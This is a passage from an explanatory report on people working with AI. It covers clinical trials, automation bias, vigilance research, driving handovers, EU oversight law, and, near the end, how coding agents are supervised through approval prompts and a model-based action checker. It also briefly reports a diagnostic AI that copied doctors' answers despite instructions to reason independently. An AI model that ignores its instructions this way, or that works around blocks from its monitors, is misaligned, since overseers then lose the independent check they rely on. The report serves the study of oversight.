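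Dividing the work may also help with other tasks. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

In 2024, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in 2026 they were associated with greater augmentation. Generative models may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with generative models may have differed in other ways. The researchers tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat these patterns as ideas for new experiments. The patterns do not show that changing how a person and an AI work together would improve their results.

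### How often the person has to choose correctly

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person answers correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2% (0.1 × 0.2). They disagree in the other 26%, made up of 18% where only the AI is right and 8% where only the person is right.

If the person makes the final decision and keeps every answer the two agree on, their joint accuracy is

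$$0.72 + 0.26\,s$$

where $s$ is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the right answer. To beat the AI's 90%, $s$ has to be above 18/26, or about 69%. To beat the person's own 80%, it only has to be above 8/26, or about 31%. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 85%, which is augmentation without any skill at choosing.

A person who accepts the AI's answer every time gets an $s$ of 69%, the same as the AI. To do better, the person has to overrule the AI sometimes and be right in more than half of those cases.

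If the person is instead right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, the threshold is still 69%, but the person can reach it by never changing their mind. The advice they accept then improves the result if it is right more than half the time. People who lean towards their own answers would therefore do well with a weaker AI and badly with a stronger one, which may partly explain the reversal.

We can apply the same calculation to the hotel reviews and the birds if we treat both as yes-or-no tasks with independent errors. For the reviews, people had to choose the right answer in 69% of disagreements to match the AI's accuracy, and they did so in about 60%. For the birds, they had to choose it in 61% to match their own unaided accuracy, and they did so in about 86%.

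Errors are rarely independent, because some cases, such as blurred images, are hard for both the person and the AI. In the next table, their accuracies stay at 80% and 90%, but the share of cases they both get wrong varies.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Correct choices needed to match the AI | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 30% | 67% | 100% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 98% |
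| 6% | 18% | 78% | 94% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 90% |

As their errors overlap more, the person has fewer chances to correct the AI and must choose correctly more often when the two disagree. In the last row, the person is wrong whenever the AI is, so even perfect choices only match the AI's accuracy. An adviser who shares fewer of the decision-maker's mistakes can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

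The formula assumes that the final answer is one of the two proposals. When people write or design something, they can combine the proposals or produce something better than either.

### Radiologists who see the AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists alone, AI alone and the two together. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw the AI's probability for each condition, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

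Accuracy here is the probability of ranking a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgements with the AI's predictions reached 0.88, so combining the two could improve on the AI alone, but only slightly.

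Radiologists and AI together did not beat the better of the two. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a condition a probability near zero and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which shows that they could use information the AI lacked.

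Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a condition or not, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. The right estimate is 75%. If the AI's prediction of 75% is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who counts the shadow and the prediction as separate evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 90%. With the weights from the study, the estimate would be about 78%, so giving the AI less weight partly offsets the double counting. In other cases, the two mistakes can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction.

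The researchers calculated that, for most cases, the best choice was to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Training them to do so might therefore change the best arrangement, but the experiment did not test such training. The AI was an image classifier first described in 2019, so the results may differ with newer systems.

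Some doctors' organizations want AI to remain a support for human judgement. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' summary of a *JAMA* article, attributes this view to the American College of Physicians and raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The X-ray results make that possibility hard to dismiss, but a single doctor's accuracy isn't the only reason to keep someone responsible for a patient.

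### Doctors using language models

In experiments with language models, doctors usually work through written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 barely helped them, although it did far better by itself.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap with a version of GPT-4 set up to work with a doctor. It gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, pointed out disagreements and criticized both. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, while another group of 43 answered first and could then revise their answers.

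| Trial | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% |

Experts gave these scores for reasoning as well as for the final diagnosis. The newer trial shows augmentation, because the doctors clearly gained from the AI, but not synergy, because the AI alone scored highest. The abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which would leave the doctors further behind. The doctors with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, too few to show that they were equally good.

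The order affected some parts of the answer more than others. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second. This may be because the AI copied the doctors. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer but, judging from the transcripts, it didn't always do so.

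The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a check of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI went second, but in only 3% when it went first and could not have seen them. If an AI repeats a doctor's mistakes, there are fewer disagreements to alert the doctor. Having the AI answer before it sees the doctor's opinion would avoid this.

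Language models can also help with decisions about treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 augmented their performance, raising scores on five cases by 6.5 percentage points but adding about two minutes to each case.

### Trials with real patients

Field trials usually compare care with AI to ordinary care and seldom include a group whose care depends on AI alone. Without an AI-only group, a trial can show augmentation, meaning that care with AI is better than ordinary care, but it can't show synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone.

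The largest example here is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final outcomes in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and Sánchez gives the earlier detection results.

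| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The group with AI had higher sensitivity, even though radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

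The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial succeeded, but the small drop in the table could be due to chance.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that the next round of screening would have found, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it isn't yet clear how much the women benefited.

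MASAI had a demanding human baseline, because the AI and usually one radiologist had to match two radiologists. But it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the combination beat the better of the two. If the AI alone would have found 7 cancers per 1,000 women with no more false alarms, involving radiologists made detection worse, whereas if it would have found 5.5, the combination did better than either. The trial also can't separate the effect of marking suspicious areas from that of choosing which mammograms got a second reader.

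Norwegian screening records suggest that AI and radiologists miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one system gave its highest score to 44.5% of the mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. Radiologists had not detected those cancers at screening, so pairing them with AI could improve detection. But a high score only marks a mammogram for attention, and someone still has to decide whether to call the woman back.

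Some tasks have no AI-only baseline because the AI can't do them alone. During a colonoscopy, software can highlight possible growths on the screen, but a doctor has to move the camera. In a trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, so the average loss they found doesn't apply to this kind of teamwork.

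Better decisions don't always lead to better health. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya and found that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when a language model checked their notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomized trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians, used the same records system with or without the model. The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days.

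Expert reviewers judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the model, according to epocrates. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. Because failure was so rare, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.6 percentage points either way, so the model could have raised or lowered the failure rate by a fifth without the trial detecting it.

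The Kenyan trial had no group treated by the model alone. Such a group would have needed a different system, because this one worked from notes a clinical officer typed while seeing the patient.

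## Why do people miss the machine's errors, and what helps?

A person with the final say improves on a machine only by noticing when it is wrong. This is hard because people accept advice without checking it enough (*automation bias*), lose attention during a long watch, and overlook things that rarely appear (the *prevalence effect*). Someone who has been watching instead of steering may have lost track of the situation when they suddenly have to take over. These problems need different remedies. A rest break might help a tired baggage screener, but it won't help an alert doctor who trusts a machine's wrong diagnosis.

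### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job leaves people with the parts they do worst. She was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The person gets whatever is left, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
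2. Nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.
3. Unused skills deteriorate, so an expert who has only been watching may steer like a beginner.
4. Good decisions depend on a mental picture of what the process is doing, and this takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
5. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work.
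6. A computer may decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The person then can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already steering.

The argument is weaker where a result is easier to check than to produce. For example, a user can see whether a robot arm has delivered the cup without knowing how to plan its path. The argument is also weaker where the system can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Bainbridge recommended that plants shut down automatically if that is simple and cheap.

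In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system that recommends an action, for example, counts as more automated than one that only analyses information. More automation was associated with better performance on routine work (average rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). It also tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of the situation.

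The trade-off was much steeper in the experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped choose or carry out the action. The correlations there were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Choosing the action themselves may keep people aware of what is going on. But the −0.90 comes from six studies at most, and the method does not account for how large each difference was.

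Whether extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose it prevents one accident per 1,000 trips when it works, but makes an accident 20 percentage points more likely when it fails. It then reduces accidents overall only if it fails on fewer than about one trip in 200.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and for each one they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

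| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done with no suggestion, and correct suggestions may account for part of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

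Some automation bias in experiments may just be carelessness. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies, which showed no bias, all used experts on realistic tasks. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

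Paying people and giving them time to check doesn't solve the problem either. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After the research they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

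The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and confirming those can make the conclusion seem more reliable than it is. Checking still helped somewhat, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

The 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73% to 74% correct, while GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time. Ten other people, who only searched the web, averaged 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the others back, but the two high scores do show that searching without the AI could reveal far more than most people with it found.

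### Long watches and rare targets

Bainbridge's half-hour limit goes back to experiments by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little further decline after that. People still caught most of the jumps after half an hour, so "impossible" is too strong a word, but missing a quarter of failures is too many for a system that relies on a person to catch every one.

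People miss rare things even when the picture stays in front of them. In Mackworth's task, a signal disappeared if the person wasn't looking, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a weapon or other target from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in a screening game, where players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

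People miss the machine's errors partly because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Their minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that it was the main reason they missed the rare ones. If so, fading attention and the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, overlap more than the usual distinction suggests.

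Rarity doesn't always have this effect: the people who sorted deferred galaxy images, described earlier, did worse on the common kind.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This prevalence effect makes their checks less productive as the machine improves. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 medical cases wrong and a reviewer catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A better AI gets only ten wrong, but the reviewer now expects few errors and catches four, leaving six. Patients are better off, but the reviewer still reads 1,000 cases to prevent four errors instead of 80.

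Adding reviewers can make the problem worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them on average, and groups of seven deciding by majority vote missed even more. To see why, suppose three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a certain cancerous cell. A majority will spot it only 35% of the time. If one vote were enough to flag a cell, they would catch it 78% of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer had an independent 5% chance of flagging a healthy cell, together they would flag 14% of healthy cells.

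### Taking back the wheel

Driving combines all these problems, and the person may have only seconds to act. In *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. More advanced systems let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of handovers from automated driving to a human driver in 2019. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to resume control, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been using a handheld device, and less time if they had already practised a takeover or the situation was urgent.

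Drivers can take hold of the wheel well before they regain full control of the car. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds for their steering to become steady again. This is the problem Bainbridge described, a missing mental picture, on a shorter timescale. A driver has to find out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving, which takes longer than grabbing the wheel.

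On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

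The safety operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier gone from two people to one in each test car, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator was therefore the only protection against a rare failure, and she had almost nothing to do the rest of the time.

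Similar failures happen in cars sold to the public. US regulators closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

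These counts show how drivers fail, but not whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. To know that, we would also need the number of miles driven with and without it on similar roads. Insurance data allow a better comparison, and in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes. The evidence is much stronger for features such as automatic emergency braking, which leave the driver in charge.

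Researchers haven't settled how much partial automation distracts people. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road, while others did not.

### What helps, and what it costs

People who commit to an answer before they see the machine's have something to compare it with. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the machine's advice or ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people least liked the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Judging every case first also uses up most of the time the machine was supposed to save.

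People who form their own judgement first may still abandon it when they see the machine's advice. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions on their own and then discussed their answers with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better than those who saw it first.

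Making people wait before they respond does little to stop them from missing rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list this among several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Another attempt used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

Showing people the machine's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and it sometimes increases trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People can still be persuaded by a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues showed half of their 192 participants the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This group was more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but no more accurate overall, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. The chatbot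 was right three times out of four, so presenting both sides equally could also weaken justified trust.

In the freelancer experiment, half the participants also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The questions didn't help, and they made the first round of recruits slightly less accurate. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a non-expert.

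A more promising approach is to warn people which cases need a closer look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

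The rating came from three AI models made by other developers, so it can fail when all three share a mistake. A green light might then make a doctor less careful than no light would. The trial also tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show which one helped.

If people miss targets because they are rare, an organization can add known targets to make them more common. Airport scanners already project fake weapons into images of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested a simpler version with 102 students, who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, helped students find more of the Ts in the original 250 without raising false alarms, though it gave them 20% more displays to search.

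The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. When people searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. This seriously limits the method's use for checking AI, because the most worrying errors may be ones that nobody has seen and that therefore can't be planted.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to simulated screening did no better than having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

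Epping and colleagues varied the feedback people received but kept the labelling task the same. They asked 290 users of a medical labelling app to look for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The feedback came from practice images with known answers, mixed in with the others. When half the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, users missed fewer of these cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

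A statistical correction did better still. With the less balanced practice images, majority votes from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%, when people gave probabilities and both the individual and group estimates were corrected against known answers. This method needs a steady supply of images with known answers, and it can't help a driver because it works on groups of labels after the fact.

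Planting a fake weapon tests the screener, but a deliberate error by the AI also gives people a reason to distrust it. This is why Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and then had to check the computer too.

People who have been taught about AI errors can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those who received recommendations with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. The trial shows that considerable bias remained after the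 course, but it can't show whether the course reduced that bias, because every doctor had taken it.

Practice is probably more useful than warnings, since drivers who have already had to take over control respond faster the next time. But Bainbridge noted that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their ordinary work gives them few chances to practise.

### Laws that require a person to watch

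Despite this record, many laws rely on human oversight to make automated decisions safe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

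Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, even though the bias occurs in the organization using the system, which controls factors such as workload and staffing.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

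Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight assume an ability people lack. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people could do what the policies asked. He thinks the rules can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use and by shifting blame from the people who chose it to the person overseeing it. The Uber operator's position illustrates this danger. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

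Defenders of human oversight can accept this evidence and still argue that oversight can work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interface design second. On this view, people fail because organizations give them too many cases, too little information or no real power to say no. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so an overworked clerk who approves everything would not satisfy it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone testing whether a given arrangement works. The remedies above give modest gains at best, and a rule that lists what overseers must be able to do doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do it.

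Experiments on biased decisions mostly support Green's view. In 2019, he and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People with the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The participants weren't judges, who have more experience and more at stake.

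The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later studied about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or a fair one, and were equally likely to follow both. Part of the difficulty is that each biased rejection may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions across groups. An overseer who sees one application at a time can't make that comparison, but an organization can make it from its records.

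## How is control shared with AI agents on long tasks?

An AI agent can spend hours on one job, editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages. It may take hundreds of actions, far more than a person can check carefully. The person therefore has to choose when to supervise it: while agreeing on a plan, before individual actions, during the work or at the end.

### One task from plan to review

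Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers cancel their own orders. The agent reads the shop's code and proposes to record cancellations in the database, write code that sends refunds, add a button, run the tests and publish the change. The developer notices that this plan would refund customers even if the parcel had already left the warehouse. Finding and correcting the mistake takes a few minutes of careful reading and one typed sentence, because the agent hasn't written any code yet.

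*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that shows the plan as a list the user can edit before the agent acts. Its designers expected users to add knowledge the agent lacks and, in some fields, to plan better than it does. They also expected a shared plan to make the work easier to follow, since the user can see how many steps are complete.

Once work begins, the agent may ask for approval before an action, such as running a command that changes the database. The developer can block that one action. The developer can read the request in seconds, but judging it means working out whether the command would change a test copy or the live shop's database.

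The developer can instead let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. If the agent starts editing code for a payment company that the shop no longer uses, the developer stops it and types a correction. The correction can redirect all the remaining work, but edits already made stay until someone reverses them. The developer also has to be watching or checking in to notice the mistake.

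To test a refund, the agent needs to log in to the payment company's website. The developer takes over the browser, enters the password and hands back control. This requires the developer's full attention, but only briefly. *CowPilot* (2025) describes a browser extension in which the agent can complete a web task alone or work with the user. Its designers consider the second mode useful for complex tasks where agents make more mistakes. Watching a whole task takes much longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

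At the end, the developer reads the changed code and tries the button. They can still reject everything, but if they only notice the refund problem now, the agent has to rewrite the refund code and its tests. If the agent has already published the change, some customers may have received both the goods and a refund.

### How many requests a day?

Settings determine how often the agent stops to ask for permission. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Under a looser setting, it edits files without asking but still asks before most other actions that could do harm. In *auto mode*, a separate model checks those actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and searches skip the check because they change nothing, and that edits inside the project, which the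 user can review later, also skip it.

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in a day: 300 reads and searches, 180 edits to project files, and 120 commands, web requests and other actions. If each approval takes ten seconds, the settings compare as follows.

| Setting | Requests a day | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 600 | 100 minutes |
| Ask about edits and commands | 300 | 50 minutes |
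| Accept edits, ask about the rest | 120 | 20 minutes |
| Auto mode | Usually none | Usually none |
| Skip all checks | 0 | 0 minutes |

Auto mode can still interrupt the user. In Anthropic's test on real actions, the checking model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about one harmless command every two days in this example. When a command is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

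The 50 minutes are only part of the burden of the old default, because each request also interrupts the developer's other work and leaves the agent idle until someone answers. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of code changes ready for review in the morning. Under the old default, the agent might have stopped at its first command to wait for approval.

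### How people's habits change with experience

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from before auto mode was a default. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The two trends are compatible because people who have switched off approvals can't refuse a bad action in advance, so they have to interrupt the agent instead.

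Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. It acknowledges that these users may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes led to no interruption.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

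The agent can also hand control back. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The reasons differed:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
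| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

A robot that signals for help during training divides the work in a similar way. In both cases, the number of requests is a poor measure of their quality, and Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Claude also categorized the data, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

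Many users had stopped approving actions one by one before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its Codex and ChatGPT Work agents normally run with what it calls auto-review and a policy on when to ask for confirmation.

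### Does frequent approval prevent harm?

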